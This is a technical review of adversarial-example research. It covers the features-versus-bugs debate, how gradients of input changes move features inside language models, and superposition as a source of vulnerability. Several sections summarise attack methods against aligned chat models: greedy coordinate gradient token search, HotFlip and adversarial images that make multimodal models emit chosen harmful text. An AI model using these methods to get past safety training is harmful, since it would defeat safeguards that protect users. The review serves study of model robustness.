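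Results about Gaussian data also do not always hold for real images. According to *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020), a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker on one simple Gaussian problem can reach perfect accuracy on clean data, even when the attack leaves almost all the training data effectively mislabelled. No similar effect occurs when classifiers are trained this way on CIFAR-10.

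### Training on perturbations

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, set out to show that photographs contain weak signals that are fragile but still predict the label. They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget. Each weak feature in the model above has a correlation of *η* before the attack and −*η* after it, so it is useful but non-robust.

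Their main experiment had five steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they picked a target class. In one version they picked it at random, and in the other they always took the next class in the list, so every deer got the target "dog".
3. They perturbed the image until the classifier gave it the target label, within an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 numbers, which run from 0 to 1, that is a change of about 0.009 each.
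4. They replaced the image's true label with the target, so that a picture of a deer now had the label "dog".
5. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on clean test images with their true labels.

They also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog and bird, and a budget of 3.

| Training data for the new classifier | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean restricted ImageNet |
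|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, almost all the training labels in the last two rows look wrong, yet the new classifiers did far better than the 10 or 11 percent expected from guessing. In the next-class version, the images labelled "dog" were deer, and only the perturbation connected them with dogs. The classifier trained on this version still gave clean photographs their true label 43.7 percent of the time, and the next class in the list only 16.2 percent of the time. If it had relied on what people see, it would have called deer dogs and scored close to zero. To recognise clean photographs of dogs, it must have learned something from the perturbations that real dog photographs also contain.

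As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier, whose predictions rarely change in response to such small changes in the input. These perturbations should contain little evidence for the target class. In the next-class version, the new classifier's accuracy on true labels fell to 5.8 percent, and it predicted the next class 65.5 percent of the time.

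The random version is weaker evidence because the perturbations may also have strengthened robust features slightly. With random targets, a robust feature is initially uncorrelated with the new label, so even a small push towards the target creates a correlation that a new classifier can learn. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on robust features alone and got 23.5 percent accuracy from the random version and 6.8 percent, which is below chance, from the next-class version. In the next-class version, the robust features are strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a small push cannot undo that.

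Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the new classifier was simply copying the old one through the perturbations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that the result also holds when the two classifiers have different architectures and, more importantly, that copying behaviour which worked only on the old classifier's training data would not help on new photographs. This seems right, and it makes the copying explanation close to their own, since what the new classifier copies has to be predictive.

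In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training images but kept ordinary training. For each image, they took an unrelated one and altered it until it produced nearly the same activations in the next-to-last layer of an adversarially trained classifier. This kept the information that the robust classifier used and discarded most of the rest. Ordinary training on the new images gave 85.4 percent accuracy on clean photographs and 48.2 percent under an L2 attack of size 0.25, compared with 95.3 and 4.5 percent for training on the original images. The fragility of an ordinarily trained classifier therefore depends largely on which signals are in its training data.

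If different networks learn the same fragile signals, attacks should also transfer between them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. Attacks built on the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that did better on clean photographs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical data.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

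Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, found perturbations for which the relabelling experiment fails. He searched for perturbations that would fool one ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, while ten others he had trained from different random starting weights still gave the image its correct label. A perturbation that adds real evidence for the target class would tend to sway the other ten too, so the search avoids it.

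He then repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of attack, under an L2 budget of 2.5:

| | Standard attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was built on | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Also fools a newly trained network | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy of the new classifier on true labels | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| How often it gives the next class instead | 27.3% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but a new classifier trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about the target class. It learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, as a person would have. With a standard attack, Nakkiran also got a weaker result than the 43.7 percent of Ilyas and colleagues, though he used a different network and a larger budget. With a per-coordinate budget of 8/255, the result was weaker still, at 23.7 percent on true labels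 and 40.4 percent on shifted ones. The fragile signals still gave accuracy well above chance, but the visible content had more influence. How much a new classifier relies on the fragile signals rather than the visible content therefore depends on the setup.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no weak signals. Every image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. After a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust. To fit a white image mislabelled "black" among nearly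 identical images labelled "white", the network has to change its prediction over a very short distance, which makes it sensitive to small changes elsewhere too.

Ordinary testing may not reveal these errors. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports simulations in which the error rate on clean test data stayed close to zero over a range of label noise levels, while the error rate under attack rose sharply.

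### Probing an attacked classifier

Another approach is to look at which concepts an attack changes inside the network. In a preliminary experiment, researchers trained linear probes for simple concepts, such as "yellow" and "sphere", on each layer of an image classifier for fruit and vegetables. They then used repeated fast-gradient-sign steps to make the classifier label an image of a lemon as a tomato. In the last layer, the oval probe's output fell as the attack progressed, and the sphere probe's output rose. In the first and middle layers, the sphere probe's output did not change. When they changed the label from lemon to banana, which is also yellow, the yellow probe's output stayed the same throughout.

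This is weak evidence that the attack works through meaningful features, even though the concepts that changed were the ones that distinguish the two fruits. The last layer feeds the classification directly, so a probe there that is meant to detect spheres may instead be detecting tomatoes. Any successful attack would then change the probe's output, including one of Nakkiran's. The researchers doubted whether their probes measured the intended concepts, described only a few examples, and did not test an attack like Nakkiran's. The early-layer results are more interesting because they suggest that a small change to the input can barely affect a concept's readout in early layers but shift it strongly in later ones.

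### What is left of the dispute

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from overfitting and other faults in a model, and say they never meant to deny it. They claim that fixing such faults will not eliminate adversarial examples while models also rely on fragile signals that predict the label. Nakkiran agrees that standard attacks exploit such signals. Engstrom and colleagues also count his result in their favour, because a new classifier learned nothing from his perturbations and they did not transfer to it, as their explanation of transfer predicts.

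A single perturbation can contain both kinds of change, so "feature" and "bug" better describe parts of a perturbation than separate classes of attack. Nakkiran describes the gradient as having one component that moves the image towards the target class and another that is unrelated to natural images. A standard attack follows both, while his attack tries to follow only the second. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses a separate name, "adversarial bugs", for attacks that do not directly use features of the data.

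The formal definition of a non-robust feature is a weaker test than the relabelling experiment. Nakkiran objects that every dataset has non-robust features under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because adding a large multiple of a direction in which natural images never vary makes any robust feature fragile but no less useful. The fragility then comes from the classifier rather than the data, as with Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such cases, but point out that the relabelling experiment would fail in them, because the perturbation would contain nothing that natural images share.

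A fragile signal that is useful on average can still be wrong about a particular image. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead points to overlapping feature directions inside the network as the cause.

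### From images to text

All of these experiments used images. The argument about training carries over best to language models, because a model trained to predict the next token also benefits from any regularity that improves its predictions, whether or not an attacker could easily reverse it. But the regularities in text may not be as fragile as those in photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the non-robust features of image classifiers were of little use in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from unlabelled data, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Next-token prediction is also self-supervised, so this finding is a reason for caution about extending the argument to text, which the paper did not test. The paper also found that self-supervised image models trained on robust features were still largely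 non-robust, so removing the fragile signals may not be enough to make a model robust.

The attack carries over less directly to language models. Reversing every weak feature by shifting it 2*η* requires a small change to every coordinate. Someone who can alter activations can change all 4,096 numbers in a Llama 3 8B activation, but someone who edits text has to replace whole tokens, and usually only a few of them. Suppose a spam filter adds up equally weak evidence from 500 words and an attacker can replace five. Those five words supply only 1 percent of the evidence. Spreading the evidence over many words therefore protects the filter, even though spreading it over many pixels exposes an image classifier to an attack that changes every pixel slightly. The attacker would do better to look for one word with a large effect.

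This protection depends on each word contributing separately to the total. In a transformer, attention can carry information from one token into the activations at many later positions, so replacing one token may shift many weak signals at once.

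## How an input change moves a feature inside a language model

A linear classifier has one fixed weight per input coordinate, so the best attack on it follows directly from the weights. A language model has many layers of attention and MLPs between its input and any later activation, and no single set of fixed weights describes how the input affects that activation. For a small enough input change, however, the layers together act almost like a linear function, and an attacker with white-box access can compute that function's weights.

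*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) studies attacks on the activations just after the embedding layer and treats the rest of the model as a single function from those activations to the logits.

### The derivative matrix

Join the embeddings of all the tokens in a prompt into one long vector *x*, and let *h*(*x*) be the activation at some later layer and position. If an attacker adds a small change *δ*, the activation becomes approximately

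*h*(*x* + *δ*) ≈ *h*(*x*) + *Jδ*

*J* is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the input. Each entry is the rate at which the activation coordinate for its row changes as the input coordinate for its column increases.

To move a feature with direction *v*, the attacker has to change the readout *v*·*h*. It changes by about

*v*·(*Jδ*) = (*J*ᵀ*v*)·*δ*

where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns exchanged. This has the same form as *w*·*δ* for a linear classifier, with *J*ᵀ*v* in place of the weights. Among all changes of L2 length *ε*, the most effective therefore points along *J*ᵀ*v*, and it moves the readout by *ε*‖*J*ᵀ*v*‖₂. The length ‖*J*ᵀ*v*‖₂ is the gain, the most that the readout can move per unit of input change. With a per-coordinate budget, the attacker matches the signs of *J*ᵀ*v* instead and moves the readout by *ε*‖*J*ᵀ*v*‖₁.

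Suppose the input has three coordinates and the activation has two, the rows of *J* are (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1), and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). Then *J*ᵀ*v* is (1.2, 0.8, −0.2) and the gain is about 1.46, so a change of length 0.1 can raise the readout by up to 0.146. If the attacker raises only the third input coordinate by 0.1, the activation moves by (0.1, −0.1), a distance of 0.14, but the readout falls by only 0.02. An input change can therefore move an activation a long way without moving a particular feature much.

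For a 20-token prompt in Llama 3 8B, *J* would have about 336 million entries. The attacker needs only *J*ᵀ*v*, which is the gradient of the readout with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds it in one backward pass without constructing *J*.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a change to a token's embedding reaches every later layer at that token's position unaltered, alongside any changes the layers make in response. If the layers did not react to the change, *J*ᵀ*v* at that position would equal *v*, and the gain would be 1 for a feature direction of length 1. The change can reach other positions only through attention. In the usual design, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so changing a token does not affect activations at earlier positions.

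### From a feature to the next token

Suppose that a model's highest logit belongs to token *s* and the attacker wants token *t*. Call the stored output vectors of the two tokens *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ, and let *h* now be the final activation. The existing margin is *m* = (*w*ₛ − *w*ₜ)·*h*, and *t* overtakes *s* when

(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)·*Jδ* > *m*

The shortest change that achieves this has a length of about *m*/‖*J*ᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ)‖₂, so the attack gets harder as the margin grows and easier as the gain grows. A tiny change may flip a near tie between "big" and "large" but may not flip a confident prediction with the same gain. To become the top choice, *t* must also have a higher logit than every other token in the vocabulary. Chatbots often pick the next token at random according to its probability. In that case, the odds of *t* against *s* change smoothly across the threshold, multiplying by about 2.7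 for each unit added to the logit difference.

Stevinson and colleagues derived the same expression for small linear networks that pass their input through a bottleneck, where *J* is the first weight matrix. When they ran projected gradient descent on trained networks of this kind, the resulting perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones (1 means an identical direction), while random perturbations scored about 0. A linear network is the easiest case because its *J* is the same for every input. In a transformer, *J* depends on the prompt, so the best direction for one prompt may be poor for another.

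An attack on a feature in a middle layer changes the output only to the extent that later layers respond to that feature. If an attacker raises the "is in French" readout by 2, and each unit raises the logit of a French word relative to its English equivalent by 0.3, the English word's margin over the French word shrinks by 0.6. An attack can also target the margin directly. Its gradient then sums the effects of every path from the input to the output, including paths through features that nobody has identified, so experiments are needed to determine whether real attacks move known features.

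Changing one token can redirect a model's whole reply, because each token it generates becomes part of the input for the next. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that once a model had begun a reply with harmful text, it would continue in the same way without further help from the attacker.

### An illustrative calculation

A prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has 81,920 input coordinates. Suppose, for illustration, that every entry in the gradient of the logit difference between *t* and *s* has a size of 0.001, and that the attacker may change each coordinate by 0.01.

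If every change has the same sign as its gradient entry, the logit difference shifts by 81,920 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.82. If the signs are random, the typical shift is √81,920 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.003. If the attacker can change only one token's embedding, the largest shift is 0.041.

Suppose also that *s* leads by 0.5, which makes it 1.6 times as likely as *t*. The aligned change puts *t* ahead by 0.32, making it 1.4 times as likely as *s*. A random change of the same size barely changes the lead, and would have to be about 286 times as large to have the same typical effect as the aligned one.

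Whether 0.01 is a small change depends on the size of the numbers in a model's embeddings, which differs between models. A longer prompt does not necessarily give the attacker a proportionally larger shift. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so if attention is spread evenly, doubling the number of tokens roughly halves the influence of each. With 40 tokens and gradient entries of 0.0005, the aligned shift would still be 0.82. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' correction for larger images follows the same logic.

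### Where the approximation fails

The linear estimate can be quite accurate inside a real model. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports a test of this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers shrank one token's activation at one layer by a chosen fraction and measured how much less likely the answer became. The median drop was within about 10 percent of the linear estimate. However, they used only eight solutions and counted only the activations with the largest effects. A median can also hide large individual errors, and an attacker would choose a more damaging change than shrinking an activation.

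Normalisation is one source of error in the linear estimate. A transformer typically rescales the activation to a standard size before attention and before the MLP. If an activation has length 10 and a push of length 1 is added at right angles to it, rescaling the result to length 1 gives a component of almost exactly 0.1 in the new direction, as the linear estimate predicts. For a push of length 30, the estimate is 3 but the actual component is only 0.95, because no component can exceed the total length. The larger push also reduces the readouts of existing features to about a third of their former values.

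Attention causes larger errors because it can switch from one position to another. Each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, scores every visible position, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If a token has a weight of 0.01, the derivative predicts that raising its score by 4.6 will increase the weight to about 0.06, but the true weight is 0.5. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight *α* becomes large only after the score has changed by about log(1/*α*), which is 4.6 for a weight of 0.01. Until then, the token seems to have almost no influence.

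Researchers who use gradients to find the important parts of a model run into the same problem. Attribution patching uses one backward pass to estimate the effect of replacing a component's activation with its value on another input. *AtP* (2024) reports that this method misses many real effects, especially those of queries and keys, the vectors whose dot products give the attention scores. Its remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead uses a reliability score to flag doubtful estimates and adds a second-order correction only to those.

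Optimised changes may cause such switches more often than natural differences do. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing a whole activation with one from another input kept 90 percent of its effect when the researchers held the attention weights fixed. When they trained an intervention to change the output, part of its effect came largely through changes in the attention weights. An attacker also optimises for an effect on the output, so the linear estimate may be least reliable for adversarial perturbations.

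A small gradient does not prove robustness, because saturated units can hide a vulnerability completely. A ReLU unit with an input of −0.1 outputs zero and has a gradient of zero, so the linear estimate predicts no effect from raising its input. But raising it by 0.5 produces an output of 0.4. Most recent language models use smoother units, but these are also nearly flat when their input is strongly negative. A similar problem arises in the flat regions that Gupta and colleagues found around each day of the week, where a gradient measured near "Monday" is a poor guide to the rapid change halfway to "Tuesday".

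Even without any of these effects, the estimate gets worse as the step gets longer. Where the function is smooth, the error grows roughly with the square of the step's length. If the predicted shift in the readout is 0.8 with an error of 0.2, halving the step gives a predicted shift of 0.4 with an error of only about 0.05. Projected gradient descent limits this error by taking many short steps, and it can follow a curved path to a change that a single linear estimate would miss.

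### Swapping one token for another

Someone who can only edit text has to jump between the fixed rows of the embedding table. Replacing one token changes the input by *e*_new − *e*_old at that position and by nothing elsewhere. If *g* is the gradient at that position of whatever the attacker wants to raise, the first-order estimate of the effect is

(*e*_new − *e*_old)·*g*

For a feature readout, *g* is the part of *J*ᵀ*v* that belongs to the replaced token. As the derivation in *CamoDocs* (2026) shows, *e*_old is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates requires only the dot products *e*_new·*g*. One backward pass is enough to rank the whole vocabulary, whereas an exact comparison would need a separate forward pass for every token. Outside attacks, *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies the formula to estimate how much each token in an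 answer contributed to the answer's reward during training.

The ranking favours long jumps, for which the estimate is least reliable. Suppose *g* is (0.5, −1) and the current embedding is (1, 1). A candidate at (2, 1) has a predicted gain of 0.5, and one at (1, −1) has a predicted gain of 2. The second looks four times as good, but it is twice as far away. With an image, the attacker could take a tenth of the step and measure the gradient again, but this isn't possible with text because no token exists a tenth of the way between two words.

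*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to attack a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. The attack used the gradient to find candidate replacements for single characters, and its search kept several of the most promising altered texts at each stage. It succeeded on 98.16 percent of the test set. In a separate test that required the classifier to be at least 50 percent confident in its wrong answer, the attack changed an average of 4.18 percent of the characters.

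Such edits lowered human readers' median accuracy only slightly, from 87.49 to 85.71 percent. The classifier was more sensitive because it built each word's vector from its letters, and changing one letter often moved that vector closer to those of unrelated words. Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked a sentiment classifier that took whole words as input, allowing only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech. They fooled it on only 2 percent of the sentences it had classified correctly. Much of the difference probably comes from the requirement to preserve meaning, which is harder to meet when replacing a word than when misspelling one.

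### Searching over text

Changing a chatbot's output usually takes several token swaps that work together. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10¹²⁵ possible strings of 25 tokens, far too many to try. There are even more possible images, but an attacker can search them by making a small, helpful change to every pixel at once and repeating. Text is harder to search because the best replacement for one token depends on the others, and a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck at a string that no single swap improves.

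Carlini and colleagues showed that existing attacks usually failed to find adversarial inputs even when such inputs were known to exist. They first used brute force to find strings that made GPT-2 produce an unlikely next token, then ran two established attacks on the same cases. The better attack solved 11.1 percent of the cases and the other 3.1 percent. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, the better attack solved only 30.6 percent. An attack's failure was therefore poor evidence that a model was robust, and the researchers conjectured that a better search would succeed against chatbots too.

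A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented a much more successful search method, greedy coordinate gradient. Each round uses gradients to shortlist swaps, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the swap with the lowest true loss. On Vicuna, an open chat model, the method produced the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that also shortlists swaps by gradient, succeeded in 25 percent, and two other earlier methods in none. The main difference from AutoPrompt is that each round considers swaps at every position the attacker controls, while AutoPrompt picks one position in advance.

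The checking makes the method compute-intensive. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) used the method for a different task, recovering an unknown input from a model's outputs, and reports about 490,700 forward passes for one run.

Later work casts doubt on how much the gradient contributes. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues found in *May I have your Attention?* (2025) that gradient-guided proposals did not significantly outperform random ones across 50 test cases with the same number of candidates per round. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction from one of the model's internal activations. This can work because the attack still uses the true loss to choose which swap to keep, so a rough shortlist is enough.

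Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the estimate directly on features by searching for texts that would strongly activate chosen sparse autoencoder directions in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among the swaps shortlisted using the gradient, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly across the ranking, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. When the researchers instead drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked ones helped more often. The gradient therefore provides some noisy information about which swaps will move a feature. Pandya and colleagues' result may differ because they tried to change a model's output, which is further from the input than most of these features and combines many of them.

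Repeated runs of the search from the same starting text also ended at different activations, with a median spread equal to 20 percent of the highest activation seen in ordinary text. Compared with a search that used no gradients, greedy coordinate gradient did better on features in early layers and slightly worse on those in the last layers. One possible explanation is that the linear estimate becomes less accurate as a change passes through more layers, but features in late layers may simply be harder to trigger.

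Three people also rated how clearly the resulting texts showed what each feature responds to. Texts that activated a feature more strongly than any known example usually showed this clearly, even when the search did not favor fluent text. So a search over text often activates a feature strongly by finding words that express it, which is less suspicious than adding invisible noise to an image.

### Images as a continuous route

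Many models that accept images give an attacker a nearly continuous input to change, unlike text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, another trained component converts these into the format of token embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the text. The attacker can compute a gradient from the output logits back to the pixels. Pixel values in a file are also discrete, but their steps are so fine that gradient methods work almost as if they were continuous.

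In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) tested the first part of this route on models that place images and texts in a shared embedding space. By making imperceptible changes to an image, they matched its embedding to that of any text they chose, with a 100 percent success rate.

Carlini and colleagues attacked four open multimodal models from input pixels to output text, and made each one produce the harmful text they wanted every time. The average L2 change ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They started from images of random noise and set no effective limit on the size of the change, so the experiment shows how easily the search succeeds, but not what an attacker could hide in a photograph. In their text experiments, existing attacks rarely worked against a language model that always produced the harmful text once the attacker could change pixels.

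Adversarial images are powerful when the attacker can compute gradients through the target model, but much less so when the attacker has to build them on other models. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes single images optimised on three multimodal models at once and then tested on a fourth. Success rates on the models used for the optimisation ranged from 31.5 to 95.6 percent. When a model was left out of the optimisation, the success rate on it was 2.3 percent for Phi, 2.6 for Qwen, 5.0 for Llama and 31.4 for LLaVA.

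The same reasoning applies to any input that reaches the model as vectors without first becoming tokens, such as a sound recording when an audio encoder feeds the language model directly. Fort points to retrieval systems that insert encoded documents straight into the model's activations, which would give whoever controls the retrieval the same kind of access. If a system first converts speech or documents to ordinary text, the attacker's change must survive that conversion, and the attacker must again search over discrete tokens.

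## Overlapping features as a source of vulnerability

A layer with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Language models probably represent more features than that. Stevinson and colleagues point out that models can refer to more place names than the residual stream has dimensions. If each feature has its own direction, some directions must overlap, and changing one feature then shifts the readouts of others. An attacker may be able to exploit these shifts.

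Shi and colleagues use the term superposition only if a single decoder can recover each overlapping feature to a stated accuracy, because overlap alone could mean that the network has lost information. Even one dimension can hold two features in superposition. For example, a network could store feature A as a positive number and feature B as a negative one, so that the activation is *a* − *b*. A ReLU unit applied to the activation returns *a* whenever B is absent, and another applied to its negative returns *b* whenever A is absent. If both features are present with strength 1, they cancel and the decoder misses both. But if each appears independently in 1 percent of inputs, they appear together in only one input in 10,000. A linear decoder does much worse, leaving at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

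### How interference adds up

If every feature direction has length 1, the readout of feature *j* is

*v*ⱼ·*h* = *a*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢ(*v*ⱼ·*v*ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is the interference. Each of the other features contributes its own strength multiplied by its overlap with feature *j*.

Suppose feature *j* overlaps with 200 others, with a dot product of +0.1 for half of them and −0.1 for the rest. An ordinary text activates only five of the 200, each at strength 1. Their contributions partly cancel, so the interference is typically about √5 × 0.1, or 0.22, and at most 0.5. If a random 100 of the 200 were active, the typical interference would be about 0.7, close to the 1 that feature *j* itself contributes at strength 1. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, with each absent from most inputs.

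A network can remove the remaining interference with a negative bias, a constant that it adds before a ReLU. With a bias of −0.5, the output is ReLU(*v*ⱼ·*h* − 0.5), which is zero for every ordinary text without feature *j*. The bias also weakens the true signal, so the output averages only 0.5 when the feature is present at strength 1.

Suppose an attacker starts from an input with none of these features and raises each of the 100 positively overlapping ones by 0.1. Each adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the readout, a fiftieth of the amount needed to overcome the bias. Together they add 1, so the output is 0.5, as if feature *j* were fully present. If the attacker had raised or lowered each one at random, the total would typically be about 0.1, which the bias would remove. The bias works for inputs with a few strong features but fails when a hundred weak ones all push the readout in the same direction.

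Many weak overlaps between features, like many pixels that each have a weak effect, mostly help an attacker who can change every coordinate a little. Suppose the attacker can set the strengths of 201 features directly, and feature *j* has an overlap of 0.1 with each of the other 200. Without overlap, only feature *j* would affect its own readout, so the gain would be 1 under either an L2 or a per-coordinate budget. With overlap, the gain is √(1 + 200 × 0.1²), or about 1.7, under an L2 budget and 1 + 200 × 0.1 = 21 under a per-coordinate budget.

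For an L2 budget, the Welch bound, a standard result about packing directions, implies that the squared gain averaged over *N* features in *m* dimensions is at least *N*/*m*, the number of features per dimension. If the directions are spread evenly, every feature has a squared gain of exactly *N*/*m*. For example, 100 evenly spread features in 20 dimensions each have a gain of √5, or about 2.2.

### Toy models with known features

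In a trained network, nobody knows the full list of features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with small networks whose inputs are the feature strengths themselves. The network multiplies the list of strengths *a* by a matrix *W*, which compresses it into fewer numbers, and then tries to reconstruct the list using the same matrix:

*h* = *Wa*,  *a*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

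The columns of *W* are the feature directions. The researchers choose how often each feature is zero. When features are zero more often, the trained network fits more of them into the same space.

Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to adversarial perturbations more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. One would expect something similar from the bound above, although the bound ignores the bias and the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that do not involve it.

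Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was active in between 10% and 100% of inputs. To count the features per dimension, they added up the squared lengths of the columns of *W* and divided by the number of dimensions. This works because the column for each feature the network represents has a length close to 1.

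When they repeated the original attack, which targets one reconstructed feature at a time, vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99. They then used a gradient attack on the whole reconstruction, with an L2 budget of a tenth of the average input length. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except that it dropped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, as in the one-dimensional example above. They don't explain this drop. It may happen because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so there are no small contributions to add up.

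Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the network, so this experiment does not vary superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis argue that this side effect should work against their result by making the network look more robust, since more ReLUs output zero and block small changes when fewer features are active.

They also tested whether causation runs the other way by training new networks on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs. At the same level of sparsity, these networks were less vulnerable and represented fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined closely, the average interference between different features was twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of features must matter as well as their number.

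### Attacks through an unrelated class

Stevinson and colleagues worked out how the arrangement of features determines the attack. In their task, the input consists of *k* groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. An encoder matrix *W*ₑ compresses the input into *m* numbers, and a decoder computes each class's score as the dot product of the compressed input and that class's vector *w*. Unlike with photographs, researchers can recalculate the correct answer after an attack, so they count a perturbation as adversarial only if it changes the model's answer without changing the correct one.

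To make class *t* overtake class *s*, an attacker has to raise *t*'s score relative to *s*'s. As with a language model's logits, the most effective perturbation of a given L2 length points along the gradient of the score difference, which here is *W*ₑᵀ(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ). The gradient's *i*th coordinate is *v*ᵢ·(*w*ₜ − *w*ₛ), where *v*ᵢ is the direction that encodes input *i*. In the trained models, all inputs in a class had nearly the same direction, and the class's decoder vector pointed the same way.

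When features overlap, an attacker can switch a model's answer from one class to another by changing only the inputs for a third. For example, a model might represent three classes in two dimensions, with A along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C along (0.71, −0.71). If the inputs for A sum to 0.8, those for B to 1 and those for C to 0, the activation is (0.8, 1) and the model correctly answers B. If an attacker raises C's sum to 0.2, the activation becomes (0.94, 0.86) and the model answers A, even though B still has the largest sum.

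According to the formula, the best way to turn B into A is to change the inputs for A, B and C in the proportions +1, −1 and +1.41. The largest change is to C, which is neither the model's original answer nor the attacker's target. This helps explain why adversarial perturbations can look arbitrary. If C instead pointed along (0.71, 0.71), it would overlap equally with A and B, and the best attack would not change its input. Stevinson and colleagues use such a pair of models to show that the number of dimensions does not determine the best attack, since both models use the same two dimensions but have different best attacks.

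Gradient search on trained models found perturbations that closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities above 0.9. Perturbations found without gradients matched it less closely. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, one gradient-free method reached a similarity of 0.79 and another 0.55.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it appears, because the formula holds for any linear map, whether or not its features overlap. An independent replication also found a close match in models with no overlap, where the attacks failed. Even random perturbations that happened to succeed had an average similarity to the formula's prediction of 0.64 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.21 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The match mainly shows that gradient search finds the best direction in a linear model. The case for superposition depends on whether that direction can fool the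 model and whether it stops doing so without the overlap.

### Removing the overlap

If a model has as many dimensions as classes, it can place all the class directions at right angles. If the directions also have equal length, each class's score is proportional to its sum, so an attacker can change the model's answer only by also changing which answer is correct. In this setting, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial perturbations in 1,000 attempts at any of the sizes they tested.

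They then increased the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classified correctly after an attack of size 0.2. The replication repeated the measurement:

| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
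| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

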